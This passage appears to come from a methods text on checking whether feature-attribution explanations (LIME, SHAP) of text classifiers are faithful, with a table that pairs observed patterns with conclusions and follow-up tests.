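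A person who wants to know why a model rejected their application needs an explanation of that particular model. Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated court judgment for which equally accurate models would yield very different explanations. They argue that giving the litigant only one of these explanations would be at least partly arbitrary, even if it were plausible. A person can see exactly how a sparse model computes its score, but two models like regressions A and B could reach the same decision about the same person on different grounds, so the choice between them would still need a justification.

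The law may not require an explanation to be faithful. Rudin noted in 2018 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, left it unclear whether an explanation of an automated decision had to be accurate or complete. Before giving someone a reason for a decision, an organisation can at least remove the cited evidence from the text and check whether the decision changes.

### From an observed pattern to a conclusion

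The table assumes that both lists cover the same words and explain the same class.

| Observed pattern | What one may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer fails to return the sparse model's contributions | The settings, the code or the comparison may be at fault, and scores for the transformer with the same settings are doubtful | Match the baseline and output scale, then start with single words before adding bigrams |
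| The scores vary when only the explainer's random seed changes | Sampling error is large enough to affect the ranking | Use more altered texts until the scores settle |
| The explainer is stable on one transformer, but the scores differ between retrained copies | The copies may use different evidence, and one explanation cannot represent them all | Test the deployed copy directly and report the spread across the others |
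| The explainer passes the recovery test and is stable, but its scores for the transformer differ from the sparse model's terms | The models may use different evidence, and the mismatch alone does not show that the explanation is wrong | Delete, replace and insert the disputed words in both models' inputs |
| LIME and SHAP disagree about the same transformer | They may measure different effects, or at least one may be inaccurate | Use the same units, masking and output scale, then test the disputed words |
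| The transformer's explanation matches the sparse model's terms much better than chance | The models may share evidence, but could still combine it differently | Change the shared words separately and together in both models' inputs |
| Removing a top-ranked word barely changes the transformer's output | The explainer may be wrong, or another word may supply the same evidence | Remove the word together with its near-synonyms |
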